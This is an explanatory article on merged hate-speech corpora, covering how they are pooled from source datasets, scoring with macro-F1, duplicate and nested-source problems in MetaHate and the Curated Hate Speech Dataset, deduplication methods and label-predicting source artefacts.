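# Bias and dataset artefacts in hate-speech corpora merged from several online sources

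## What a merged hate-speech corpus is and how it is built

A hate-speech classifier is a program that sorts online posts into hateful and not hateful, and researchers train it on examples that people have labelled. Most collections of labelled examples are small, so many researchers pool several existing ones into a single large dataset, called a merged corpus. Each collection in it is a source corpus, such as a few thousand tweets about an election or sentences from a white supremacist forum. Source corpora differ in where their posts came from, how their makers searched for them and what the makers counted as hate, and these differences remain after pooling. A classifier can learn these differences instead of learning to recognise hate speech, and so score well on test posts from the same pool but much worse on posts from elsewhere.

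### The labelling task and its scores

Scholars do not agree on what hate speech is. In *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025) note that legal definitions vary by country, platforms often keep their rules vague, and researchers shape definitions to suit their projects. They adopt a definition by Fortuna and Nunes, "language that attacks or diminishes, that incites violence or hate against groups", where the group shares a characteristic such as religion, national origin, sexual orientation or gender identity. To turn such a definition into data for building a detector, dataset makers collect posts, give annotators written instructions, and combine the annotators' answers into a label for each post. Often the label is yes or no. Some datasets add a category for language that is offensive but not hateful,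 and others separate racism from sexism.

In the next step, called supervised learning, the program receives posts with their labels and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The labels are its only information about what counts as hate speech, so it can use any pattern in the text that predicts them.

To see how well the program has learned, researchers run it on labelled posts that they kept out of training. Precision is the share of the posts it flagged as hateful that really are hateful. Recall is the share of the hateful posts that it flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

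F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. Researchers can also compute F1 for the not-hate class by treating "not hate" as the class to detect. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, with each class weighted equally regardless of how many posts it has.

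Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is simple but misleading when one class is rare. If 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, a program that answers "not hate" every time is 90% accurate. A program that finds 60 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones is also 90% accurate.

| | Always "not hate" | Finds 60, wrongly flags 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision on hate | 0 (by convention) | 0.50 |
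| Recall on hate | 0 | 0.60 |
| F1 on hate | 0 | 0.55 |
| F1 on not-hate | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The two programs have the same accuracy, though the first is useless because it labels every post as not hateful. If a share *p* of the posts is not hateful, this program has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1 on the not-hate class. Its F1 is therefore 2*p*/(1 + *p*) on that class and 0 on the hate class, so its macro-F1 is *p*/(1 + *p*), which cannot exceed 0.5. When 99% of posts are not hateful, its accuracy is 99% but its macro-F1 is about 0.50.

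The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 matters for published results. *MetaHate* (Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar, 2024) tested several classifiers on a merged corpus in which 79% of the posts are not hateful. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, used weighted word counts and reached an accuracy of 0.85 and a macro-F1 of 0.74. BERT, a pretrained language model that was then a common choice for the task, reached 0.89 and 0.80. Always answering "not hate" would have scored 0.79 and 0.44 on the same mix of posts, so its accuracy would have been only six points below the support vector machine's. For this reason, macro-F1 has become the usual measure, and *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (El-Bahnasawi, 2025) describes it as the standard score for comparing studies.

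### Why researchers merge

*Data Integration for Toxic Comment Classification* (Risch, Schmidt and Krestel, 2021) attributes the small size of most datasets to the cost of good annotation and the variety of the task, since every new language or set of categories needs its own examples. El-Bahnasawi notes that 14 of the 28 datasets in the survey by Bäumler and colleagues hold only 5,000 to 15,000 samples.

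Many datasets are also narrow. The datasets gathered for *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) include one of 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, one on prejudice against East Asians during the Covid-19 pandemic, and one only on hate towards immigrants and women. The choice of platform narrows them further. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, found that 12 of the 29 English hate-speech datasets they could obtain consisted entirely of tweets and three more partly of tweets. Where they could infer a tweet author's location, it was usually the United States or the United Kingdom.

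Hateful posts are also rare. Their prevalence, the share of posts in a given place that are hateful, is commonly assumed to be around 1% on social media, according to Antypas and Camacho-Collados. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, also found hateful texts to be rare when they collected forum and discussion pages without searching for hateful terms. Four language models labelled about 240,000 of the texts, and over 97% came out neutral however the researchers combined the models' answers. This figure is rough because it relies on machine labels.

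Few teams can pay for 100,000 annotators' judgements, so they collect posts where hate is likely, by searching for slurs, following hashtags or choosing forums with a bad reputation. This biases each dataset, and datasets are merged in the hope that the combined sample will be more balanced. Mody, Huang and Alves de Oliveira (2022) argue in *A curated dataset for hate speech detection on social media text* that earlier single-source datasets could not represent the variety of hateful content. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) likewise merges Bangla data across platforms, annotation schemes and topics to get closer to the mixture found in real use.

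### How the merging works

Building a merged corpus starts with a search for existing datasets. Tonneau and colleagues took 80 candidates in eight languages from an online catalogue of hate-speech data, added 20 from a published survey, and found another 43 through Google. They kept the 75 that had documentation, could be obtained, and dealt with hate speech as the United Nations defines it. They rejected many candidates for covering toxic or offensive language in general. Piot and colleagues examined more than 60 datasets and kept the 36 whose texts were in English, written by people on social media, and labelled under a definition close to their own.

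The datasets found in a search come in different formats, and some can no longer be downloaded in full. Risch and colleagues had to convert spreadsheets, database dumps and text files with multi-line records into one format. Twitter's rules let researchers share tweet IDs but usually not the text, so anyone reusing such a dataset had to download the tweets again. Antypas and Camacho-Collados did this for three datasets and found that about 10,000 tweets were no longer available. Piot and colleagues could not get the password for two editions of a shared-task dataset. From another dataset of 28,309 posts, they could get only the 6,157 from Whisper, an app for anonymous posts. A merged corpus therefore contains only the data still available when it was built, which may be much less than the original annotators labelled.

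The compilers then write a label mapping, a rule that converts each source corpus's categories into those of the merged corpus. Most choose two classes, hate and not hate. Piot and colleagues did so because about half of their source corpora already had two classes, and because reducing many categories to two is easy, while splitting two into more would mean annotating the posts again.

The compilers then clean the text. Mody and colleagues removed links and user mentions, turned emojis into words, expanded contractions such as "can't", wrote out numbers, stripped punctuation and corrected misspelled profanities. Antypas and Camacho-Collados removed links and mentions, and used a language-identification program to discard non-English tweets. Earlier cleaning by the makers of the source corpora can remain visible in the merged corpus. Piot and colleagues noticed that "user" was one of the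 twenty most frequent words in theirs, partly because some source corpora had "user" in place of every user mention.

Compilers usually also delete duplicate posts, since the same tweet can appear in several source corpora. Some then use balanced resampling, which makes the classes equal in size by dropping, copying or generating examples. Augmentation generates altered copies of existing posts, for instance by swapping words for synonyms. Mody and colleagues used it, and also dropped harmless posts, to make a balanced version of their corpus with about 726,000 samples.

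The last step is to split the merged corpus into training and test data. Piot and colleagues set aside 20% of their corpus for testing. Antypas and Camacho-Collados used 70% of each source corpus for training, 10% for adjusting settings and 20% for testing, except where its creators had published their own split. Mody and colleagues shuffled the posts and divided them into five parts for cross-validation, in which each part serves once as test data. In all three cases the training and test posts come from the same source corpora, so a classifier can raise its test score by learning the quirks of those corpora. If copies of a post end up in both the training and test data, which is called leakage, the classifier can also label the test copy correctly from memory.

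Researchers can use two stricter designs to avoid testing a classifier on the sources it was trained on. In a cross-dataset test, they train it on one dataset and test it on another. In a held-out-source test, they train it on all the source corpora but one and test it on the one they left out.

### Three merged corpora

Three English-language mergers from 2022 to 2024 show how much the products of this procedure can vary.

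The Curated Hate Speech Dataset of Mody and colleagues has 451,709 sentences from 18 sources. Nine of the sources are on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions and datasets, and four are on the code-sharing site GitHub. The rest come from Hugging Face, Mendeley Data and two other websites. About 17.8% of the sentences are hateful. The paper's abstract gives 371,452 sentences as hateful and 80,250 as not hateful, as does the download page, *A Curated Hate Speech Dataset* (Mody, Huang and Alves de Oliveira, 2022), but the body of the paper has these counts reversed. The body must be right, since it also gives the hateful share as 17.8%, which fits only the smaller count.

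MetaHate, by Piot and colleagues, is much larger, with 1,226,202 posts from 36 datasets. Of these posts, 253,145 (20.64%) are labelled as hate. They come from ten places, including Twitter, Facebook, Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia, Gab (a social network popular on the far right) and Stormfront (a neo-Nazi forum). One of the 36 datasets is the Curated Hate Speech Dataset, which is itself a merged corpus.

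Antypas and Camacho-Collados used only Twitter data. Their unified set has 83,230 tweets from 13 datasets, and 33% of the tweets are hateful. They dropped posts from Reddit, YouTube and elsewhere because tweets are shorter and have their own conventions, such as retweeting.

| Merged corpus | Source datasets | Posts | Hateful | Accuracy of always "not hate" | Its macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
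| Curated Hate Speech Dataset | 18 | 451,709 | 17.8% | 82% | 0.45 |
| MetaHate | 36 | 1,226,202 | 20.6% | 79% | 0.44 |
| Unified Twitter set | 13 | 83,230 | 33% | 67% | 0.40 |

*MetaHate*, the Curated Hate Speech Dataset and the corpora merged by Antypas and Camacho-Collados all contain far more hate than the roughly 1% that researchers assume for social media at large. They differ in how well they preserve provenance, the record of each post's source corpus, platform and collection method. The data card for *MetaHate* lists two fields per post, the text and a label of 0 or 1. The main file of the Curated Hate Speech Dataset has the same two columns, although a folder of raw data is also available. Someone who downloads only either finished file cannot directly check whether posts from one source are mostly hateful and posts from another mostly harmless. Antypas and Camacho-Collados kept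 track of the source corpora in their experiments and published the number of hateful and harmless tweets from each.

### Other mergers, up to 2026

The practice is older than these three corpora and is still spreading. The 2021 collection by Risch and colleagues covered more than 40 datasets in 13 languages, with 812,993 samples in all. It is software that downloads the data and converts them to a common format, and users can change its label mapping. Tonneau and colleagues also built merged corpora from the datasets they surveyed. The first version of their *English Hate Speech Superset* combined all the English datasets that were available in April 2024 and met their criteria. It had 338,072 posts, and later versions have about 360,000.

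Other researchers now use the superset as though it were a primary source. El-Bahnasawi added it to HateBase, another unified dataset, and after cleaning had about 530,000 posts, a third of them hateful. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) uses it as a ready-made two-class benchmark. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) takes its English, German, French and Spanish training posts from the supersets to study how well classifiers carry over between 14 languages. Each reuse adds a layer of processing between the people who first collected the posts and the user.

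*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) combines tweets from American extremist groups, posts from Gab and Reddit, and sentences from Stormfront into a set of more than 54,680 samples. *BengaliSent140* (2026) merges seven Bengali datasets from Kaggle and GitHub, with 68,548 samples labelled as hate and 71,244 as not hate.

Researchers still pool datasets to train large language models. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, trained one on 649,761 examples from 36 English datasets. They name MetaHate and the 2023 Twitter set as predecessors, but unlike both, they keep the original labels largely unchanged. The model gets a separate question for each dataset's categories, so the categories don't all have to be reduced to hate and not hate.

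### Artefacts

An artefact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the label because of how people collected or processed the data, not because of what hate speech is. A corpus can contain many artefacts even if every label is correct.

In a source artefact, the origin of a post predicts its label. This can happen only when a dataset has more than one source, and pooling causes it because the share of hateful posts differs from one source to the next. The unified Twitter set includes 5,392 tweets from a multilingual dataset by Ousidhoum and colleagues, all labelled "hate", which make up about a fifth of the hateful tweets in the set. A classifier that could recognise tweets from that dataset by some habit of wording or formatting would label them all correctly, whatever their content.

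A label artefact comes from combining labels from annotators who answered different questions or followed different rules. Dang and colleagues merged sixteen datasets in four languages into the classes Hate and Neutral. Three of these datasets had distinguished hateful posts from merely offensive ones, and the merged corpus counts both as Hate. A tweet that swears without attacking any group can therefore be labelled Hate if it comes from one of those three datasets, and Neutral if it comes from one whose annotators looked only for attacks on groups. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the merged class is a simplification and ask readers to bear this in mind when comparing results across datasets.

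In a topic artefact, a subject or word predicts the label because of how the dataset's makers searched for posts. Risch and colleagues give the example of a 2018 dataset whose makers filtered Twitter for words such as "muslim", "refugee" and "terrorist" and for hashtags such as #banislam, so every hateful tweet in it contains at least one of the search terms. Once such a dataset is merged into a corpus whose harmless posts are mostly about other things, the word "refugee" alone becomes evidence of hate, and a classifier trained on that corpus may flag a charity's appeal for blankets for refugees.

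## The same posts arriving more than once

People sometimes download a public hate-speech dataset from its makers' page, rename or clean it, and upload it to another site. A compiler who collects both versions gets the same posts twice. Adding an existing merged corpus also creates repeats if it contains datasets the compiler already has from other sources. Both seem to have happened in the Curated Hate Speech Dataset and MetaHate.

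### Re-uploads and nested mergers

In 2017 Thomas Davidson and colleagues published 24,783 tweets that they had found with a list of hate terms and labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Their GitHub page is one of the 18 sources that Mody and colleagues list for the Curated Hate Speech Dataset. The list also includes two Kaggle pages that appear to hold the same tweets. One has almost the same name as the GitHub page, and the other has "tweets-by-davidson-et-al" in its address.

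Piot and colleagues noticed repeated datasets in the list when they prepared the corpus for MetaHate. They downloaded 842,334 posts and had 560,385 left after removing duplicates, a third fewer. Both figures exceed the 451,709 sentences in the finished file that Mody and colleagues describe, so Piot and colleagues probably started from the folder of raw data. Cleaning may explain part of the remaining gap, because posts that differ only in punctuation or user mentions become identical once those are removed.

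Piot and colleagues then combined the whole corpus of Mody and colleagues with 35 other datasets to make MetaHate. The Mody corpus supplied 560,385 of the 1,667,496 entries, or about a third. At least five of the other 35 datasets are also on Mody and colleagues' source list: Davidson's tweets, the multilingual set by Ousidhoum and colleagues, the 2019 edition of the HASOC shared task, a Reddit cyberbullying set called BullyDetect, and a Kaggle set by Munki Albright. These five hold about 62,000 posts in total. A second round of deduplication, across all 36 datasets, removed 441,294 entries (26%) and left 1,226,202 posts in the published corpus.

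This second round cannot have removed most of the posts found only in the nested corpus, the Curated Hate Speech Dataset. The other 35 datasets have 1,107,111 entries in total, 119,091 fewer than the finished MetaHate corpus, so at least that many MetaHate posts must come only from the nested corpus. Recording which of the 36 datasets these posts came from would still not identify their platform or search method.

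Nesting can also bring in material that the compilers of the outer corpus meant to exclude. Piot and colleagues left out Dynamic Hate, a set of 41,135 sentences generated for the purpose, because they class it as synthetic. Yet Mody and colleagues list a Kaggle page called "dynamically-generated-hate-speech-dataset". Unless they dropped those sentences before publishing, the sentences entered MetaHate through the nested corpus. In that case, a researcher who reads that MetaHate excludes Dynamic Hate might use it as an outside test for a classifier trained on MetaHate, and so test the classifier on its own training data.

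### Two records that lost their origin

MetaHate also includes four datasets that Piot and colleagues found on Kaggle and Hugging Face without an accompanying paper. They record one, uploaded to Kaggle by a user with the initials SR, as 159,571 Twitter posts with the labels malignant, highly malignant, rude, threat, abuse and loathe. Another contains 223,549 Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit, with the labels toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate.

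The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments in the Jigsaw competition data, 223,549 in total. The supposed Twitter set is exactly the size of the training part, and its six labels match Jigsaw's one to one, with "malignant" for "toxic" and "loathe" for "identity hate". The "Twitter posts" are therefore almost certainly the Jigsaw training comments with renamed labels. The sizes that Piot and colleagues list for the 36 datasets add up to 1,667,496 only if both sets are included, so both went into the merger. The Curated Hate Speech Dataset may have brought in the same comments a third time, since its source list includes a Kaggle page called "malignant-comment-classification".

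If the texts are unchanged, deduplication removed the extra copies, and the 159,571 comments would account for 36% of the 441,294 entries it deleted. The recorded source of the comments is still wrong, so anyone who used it to compare platforms would count discussions between Wikipedia editors as tweets.

Another source of the Curated Hate Speech Dataset appears to be in the wrong language. Mody and colleagues describe their sentences as English, but one of their sources is *FRENK-hate-hr*, which is tagged as Croatian on its Hugging Face page and has between 10,000 and 100,000 entries. According to CLARIN.SI (2021), the full FRENK dataset consists of comments on posts about migrants and LGBT people that news outlets in Croatia, Britain and Slovenia published on Facebook. Hugging Face hosts the English part on a separate page. The compilers mention a "language correction" step but don't explain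 it, so it may have filtered out some or all of the Croatian comments.

### How matching finds copies, and what it misses

The simplest way to find copies is exact matching, which keeps one post from each set of character-for-character identical posts. It never removes a post unless an identical one remains, but it misses copies that differ by even one character. Many compilers therefore normalise the text first by lowercasing it, replacing user mentions and links with fixed placeholders, and sometimes stripping punctuation. This finds retweets and replies that differ only in the name of the person addressed. It can also merge posts that should stay separate, such as the same three words sent to different people in different conversations.

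Removing duplicates before cleaning the text can miss posts that become identical only after cleaning. When El-Bahnasawi merged HateBase with the English Hate Speech Superset, he removed 14,700 duplicates from about 590,000 posts, or 2.5%. He lists this step before lower-casing and the removal of emojis, links and mentions. If he worked in that order, any such posts stayed in, and his random split could have put one copy in training and another in the test set.

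Finding copies with small changes requires a measure of similarity. A common one is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Another is the Jaccard similarity, which is calculated by breaking each text into overlapping pieces, called shingles, and dividing the number of distinct shingles the two texts share by the number of distinct shingles that appear in either text. It runs from 0 to 1.

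Cleaning of the kind that Mody and colleagues applied would turn the post "You can't fix 3 idiots!" into "You cannot fix three idiots". A good deduplication method should match these two versions as copies, but it should keep both "Refugees are welcome here" and "Refugees are not welcome here", which differ by one word.

| Method | The cleaned copy | "welcome" and "not welcome" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Misses the copy | Keeps both |
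| Lower case, no punctuation, then exact matching | Misses the copy | Keeps both |
| Edit distance, match at 20 or less | 8 edits: finds the copy | 4 edits: wrongly deletes one |
| Shingles of 5 characters, match at 0.8 or more | 0.24: misses the copy | 0.64: keeps both |

No method in the table gets both pairs right. A fixed edit distance is also too generous with short posts. The distance between two texts cannot exceed the length of the longer one, so with a limit of 20 edits, any two posts of 20 characters or fewer count as near-duplicates, whatever their content. Comparing shingles has the opposite problem and misses copies of short posts. Changing one character in the middle of a 100-character post alters five of its 96 five-character shingles and lowers the similarity only to 0.90. The same change in a 25-character post lowers it to 0.62. With a threshold of 0.8, one such change is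 enough for the method to miss a copy of any post shorter than 49 characters.

Size is a further difficulty. The 1,667,496 entries of MetaHate before deduplication form about 1.4 trillion pairs, too many to compare one by one on ordinary equipment. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which deduplicates web text pooled from several sources, uses a common shortcut called MinHash. The program reduces each document's five-character shingles to 112 numbers, chosen so that two documents agree on each number with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity *s*. It then divides the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight and compares only documents that agree on a whole band. The chance that a pair reaches this comparison is

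1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 92% for 0.8 and nearly 100% for 0.9. The program joins all pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8 into clusters and keeps one document from each. The shortcut therefore loses some copies near the threshold in exchange for skipping nearly all the hopeless comparisons.

### What removing duplicates did to scores

Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, found exact duplicates in 18 of 20 social-media datasets. The datasets covered offensive language, misinformation, stance, and sentiment and related tasks, with five in each group. They counted the posts left after exact matching, after replacing user mentions and links with placeholders, and after removing near-duplicates with an edit-distance threshold of 20.

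The 2016 dataset by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, one of the field's oldest and most used, shrank from 16,909 posts to 16,851, then to 16,568, and finally to 13,364, with nearly all of the loss in the last step. Some of the loss may come from applying a fixed threshold to short tweets, but Mu and colleagues also found that datasets with many duplicates usually came from keyword searches, which tend to return many versions of the same phrase.

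To see whether duplicates inflate test scores, the researchers trained BERTweet, a language model pretrained on tweets, on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the other 20%. They then trained it again without the training posts identical to a test post, and a third time without those that were nearly identical. The test set stayed the same, and each F1 score is the average of three runs.

| Dataset | Posts | Left without near-duplicates | F1, all training posts | F1, no exact copies of test posts | F1, no near-copies either |
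|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Offensive language* | | | | | |
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,909 | 79.0% | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| TBO | 4,000 | 98.7% | 69.4 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| OLID | 14,100 | 81.6% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| Founta and colleagues | 99,996 | 81.5% | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| HatEval | 19,600 | 91.0% | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| *Misinformation* | | | | | |
| Twitter 15 | 1,490 | 90.2% | 60.4 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
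| Twitter 16 | 818 | 90.5% | 62.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 |

The scores on the five offensive-language datasets barely changed, and HatEval's rose by two points. None of these changes was statistically significant. Among the five misinformation datasets, scores fell by almost 20 points on Twitter 16 and about three on Twitter 15, and changed by less than a point on the other three.

This pattern is more likely due to how clearly the wording indicates the label than to the share of duplicates, since Waseem and Hovy's dataset has about twice the near-duplicate share of Twitter 16. A classifier can often label a tweet containing a slur correctly without having seen a copy, but the wording of a rumour usually does not show whether it is true, so having seen another tweet about the same rumour helps a lot. Mu and colleagues found that their models correctly labelled about 99% of the duplicated test posts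 in the misinformation datasets.

The experiment is weaker for small datasets, because removing copies also leaves less training data. Twitter 16 has only about 650 training posts before deduplication, and Mu and colleagues report no comparison in which they removed the same number of posts at random. They also saved the model after each of the last five passes through the training data, and report that deduplication changed the ranking of these five versions in 17 of 19 datasets. For HatEval, however, the five versions scored within one point of each other, so chance alone could have reordered them.

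The evidence for hate speech is that duplicates within one dataset raise scores by about a point at most. A merged corpus can contain many more duplicates than a single dataset, because it may include a whole source two or three times.

### Three ways that copies do harm

Mu and colleagues tested for leakage, where copies of test posts end up in the training data. Suppose a compiler shuffles a corpus with undetected copies and sets aside 20% for testing. If a test post has one other copy, that copy has an 80% chance of being in the training data. If it has two, the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The test score then partly reflects memorisation. A classifier that correctly labels 80% of new posts and 99% of those it saw in training will show an accuracy of 85.7% when 30% of the test posts have copies in the training data.

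Nested corpora cause leakage that a careful split does not prevent. To test on an unfamiliar source, a researcher might hold out Davidson's tweets from the 36 datasets in MetaHate. If the Curated Hate Speech Dataset stays in the training data, so do the same tweets, because that dataset also contains them. The classifier then appears to work on an unfamiliar source even though it was trained on the test tweets.

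Copies of a post can also have different labels, because different annotators judged them or because two compilers used different label mappings. Deduplication then needs a rule for handling the conflict. Edman and colleagues removed 25,147 duplicates (3.7%) when they built their merged set. Where labels from different datasets conflicted, they reduced them to two classes and kept "hateful or offensive" if the labels still differed. Mu and colleagues advise discarding every post with conflicting labels unless someone annotates it again. Keeping the harsher label raises the share of hate in the corpus, whereas discarding the posts removes those on which people disagreed. Piot and colleagues give each post in MetaHate one label but do not explain how they settled conflicts.

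Copies that remain in the training data also give their source extra weight. Training usually minimises the average error over all rows, so a post that occurs three times counts three times. If all three uploads of Davidson's tweets were complete, they made up 8.8% of the 842,334 posts that Piot and colleagues downloaded, but only 4.4% of the posts left after deduplication. Training a classifier on the download would then give Davidson's search terms and labelling rules twice the weight they would have after deduplication. Compilers sometimes copy posts deliberately to balance the classes, but then they know which posts they copied.

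### Tracing lineage as well as wording

Text matching cannot establish that two datasets came from the same source if someone has since rewritten the posts. Some audits from 2026 therefore trace which dataset or post each item came from. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) uses a simple version of this approach. It counts a dataset once even if it covers two languages, and it does not count a new test of an old dataset as another dataset. A similar rule would treat the three Davidson pages as one source and cut the 18 sources of the Curated Hate Speech Dataset to 16.

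The largest lineage studies concern the data used to train language models after their initial training. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to read the documentation, code pages and papers of 83 popular datasets, extract their sources, and repeat the process for each source. Human reviewers checked doubtful cases. This produced a network of 430 datasets joined by 971 links. In 17 of the 83, more than 1% of the items were exact repeats. One of these, open-instruct-v1, was 46% redundant because it included one dataset twice, once separately and once within a larger dataset. Another contained 38% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, which its makers had inherited from datasets further up the chain rather than added directly. Dynamic Hate appears to have entered MetaHate the same way.

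*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) found benchmarks in training sets for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some problems had been rewritten as multiple-choice questions and were only about 80% similar to the originals, so text matching probably undercounts the overlap. Reading each dataset's documentation can reveal overlap that text matching misses, but only where the makers recorded their sources.

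In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) measured how much text matching misses in a merged mental-health corpus. They pooled five public collections, mostly of Reddit posts, and mapped their labels to anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. Of the 262,276 records in the resulting file, 113,081 were augmented copies, which the compilers had made by swapping synonyms and deleting words in posts from the three smaller classes.

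They first split the file at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. MinHash flagged 29.1% of the 26,228 test records as near-duplicates of training records. The file did not record which post each augmented copy came from, so they inferred its parent by finding the most similar original in the same class. By this measure, 50.2% of the test records had a parent, a copy or a sibling in training. Of the 18,606 test records that MinHash had not flagged, 5,588 (30.0%) had such a relative.

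Boulila and colleagues then rebuilt the split. They divided only the original posts, assigned each copy to the same part as its parent, and discarded the copies that fell outside training. In the new test set, MinHash flagged 0.37% of posts. A comparison by meaning, which represents sentences as lists of numbers, flagged 0.78%, including reposts that began with the same words as a training post and then diverged. Removing everything that either check flagged barely changed the macro-F1, from 0.8436 to 0.8440.

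Nearly all the repetition in this corpus came from deliberate augmentation, so the percentages do not estimate how often re-uploaded hate-speech datasets overlap. They do show that a filter for similar wording can leave a large share of related records in place. Because the compilers had not kept source names, author names or dates when they merged the five collections, Boulila and colleagues could not check whether posts by the same author or from the same discussion were on both sides of the split.

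## When a post's origin predicts its label

Even after every duplicate is removed from a merged corpus, its source corpora still differ in their share of hateful posts and in recognisable features such as post length, spelling, or the placeholders that replace user names. Where both kinds of difference exist, a classifier can reduce its training error by learning which corpus a post resembles and predicting that corpus's most common label.

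### How form comes to predict the label

The share of hateful posts varies widely between pooled corpora. Dang and colleagues merged HateXplain, where they count 59% of posts as hateful, with a sexism dataset where they count 13%. In the pool used by *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, 36% of the Gab and Reddit posts are hateful, but only 11% of the sentences from Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. A classifier that recognised Stormfront's style would lower its error on this pool by leaning towards "not hate" for those sentences.

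Posts also differ in form from one platform to another. The survey *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) lists linguistic style, grammatical correctness and the deliberate disguising of words among the properties that vary by platform. *ConvAbuse* (2021), which presents a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots, adds length to these properties. Wikipedia comments can be very long, Twitter's character limit keeps tweets short, and messages to chatbots are shorter still. In a large set of Wikipedia comments, "wikipedia", "article" and "edit" are among the most common words.

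Piot and colleagues found that "article" is also among the twenty most frequent words in MetaHate and among the leading words of its harmless posts. They took the harmless vocabulary as a sign of more positive and constructive writing, but a simpler explanation is that many of the harmless posts come from Wikipedia editors discussing articles.

Suppose corpus A has 1,000 posts, 900 of them hateful, and corpus B has 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. A placeholder for user names occurs in 60% of A's posts and 5% of B's. Within each corpus, the placeholder is equally common in hateful and harmless posts, so it does not help distinguish them. In the merged corpus, it predicts the hateful label because it is more common in A, where most posts are hateful.

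After pooling, 650 posts contain the placeholder. Of these, 600 come from A (540 hateful) and 50 from B (5 hateful), so 84% of the posts with the placeholder are hateful. Of the 1,350 posts without it, 455 are hateful, or 34%. In general, for a marker unrelated to hate within each corpus,

P(hate | marker) = Σ P(corpus | marker) × P(hate | corpus)

where the sum runs over the source corpora. The marker becomes informative only if the corpora differ both in how often it occurs and in their share of hate. If both corpora were half hateful, the answer would be 50% with or without the placeholder.

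### A rule that sees only the corpus name

Antypas and Camacho-Collados published label counts for each of their 13 source corpora, which makes it possible to calculate how well a tweet's origin alone predicts its label. A rule that gives every tweet the majority label of its source corpus would label all tweets from three corpora "hate" and all tweets from the other ten "not hate".

| Source corpus | Hateful | Not hateful | Rule's answer | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
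|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ousidhoum and colleagues | 5,392 | 0 | Hate | 100% | 0.50 |
| East Asian prejudice | 3,727 | 105 | Hate | 97% | 0.49 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 1,498 | 426 | Hate | 78% | 0.44 |
| HatEval | 5,303 | 7,364 | Not hate | 58% | 0.37 |
| Founta and colleagues | 889 | 1,267 | Not hate | 59% | 0.37 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 2,485 | 5,074 | Not hate | 67% | 0.40 |
| HateXplain | 2,562 | 5,678 | Not hate | 69% | 0.41 |
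| Davidson and colleagues | 1,363 | 4,088 | Not hate | 75% | 0.43 |
| Waseem | 393 | 1,246 | Not hate | 76% | 0.43 |
| HASOC | 1,237 | 4,348 | Not hate | 78% | 0.44 |
| 2020 US election | 351 | 2,647 | Not hate | 88% | 0.47 |
| "Call me sexist, but" | 1,237 | 10,861 | Not hate | 90% | 0.47 |
| OLID | 1,142 | 12,547 | Not hate | 92% | 0.48 |
| **All tweets pooled** | 27,579 | 55,651 | | 79% | 0.71 |

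The rule labels 65,737 of the 83,230 tweets correctly, or 79%, against 67% for always answering "not hate". It flags 11,148 tweets as hateful, of which 10,617 are, for a precision of 0.95. It misses the other 16,962 hateful tweets, for a recall of 0.38. Its F1 is 0.55 on hate and 0.86 on not-hate, and its macro-F1 is 0.71, against 0.40 for always answering "not hate".

Within any one corpus, the same rule cannot tell tweets apart because it gives them all the same label, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.5. (For the corpus with no harmless tweets, F1 on the empty class is set to zero in the table.) The average over the twelve corpora that have both classes is 0.43. The pooled score is much higher than the score on any single corpus because the rule gives different labels to different corpora, and those differences improve the score only when the corpora are pooled.

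A pooled score therefore mixes the ability to tell hateful posts from harmless ones with the ability to tell corpora apart. Scoring each source corpus separately removes the second, because all posts in a corpus have the same origin. Antypas and Camacho-Collados do this, averaging macro-F1 over the twelve test sets. Their best classifier reaches 0.71 and the rule gets 0.43, so the classifier must have learned a good deal beyond what the corpus name can provide. Separate scores also make it possible to see failures that are lost in an average. On the East Asian corpus, their BERT model scored 0.493, the same as always answering "hate".

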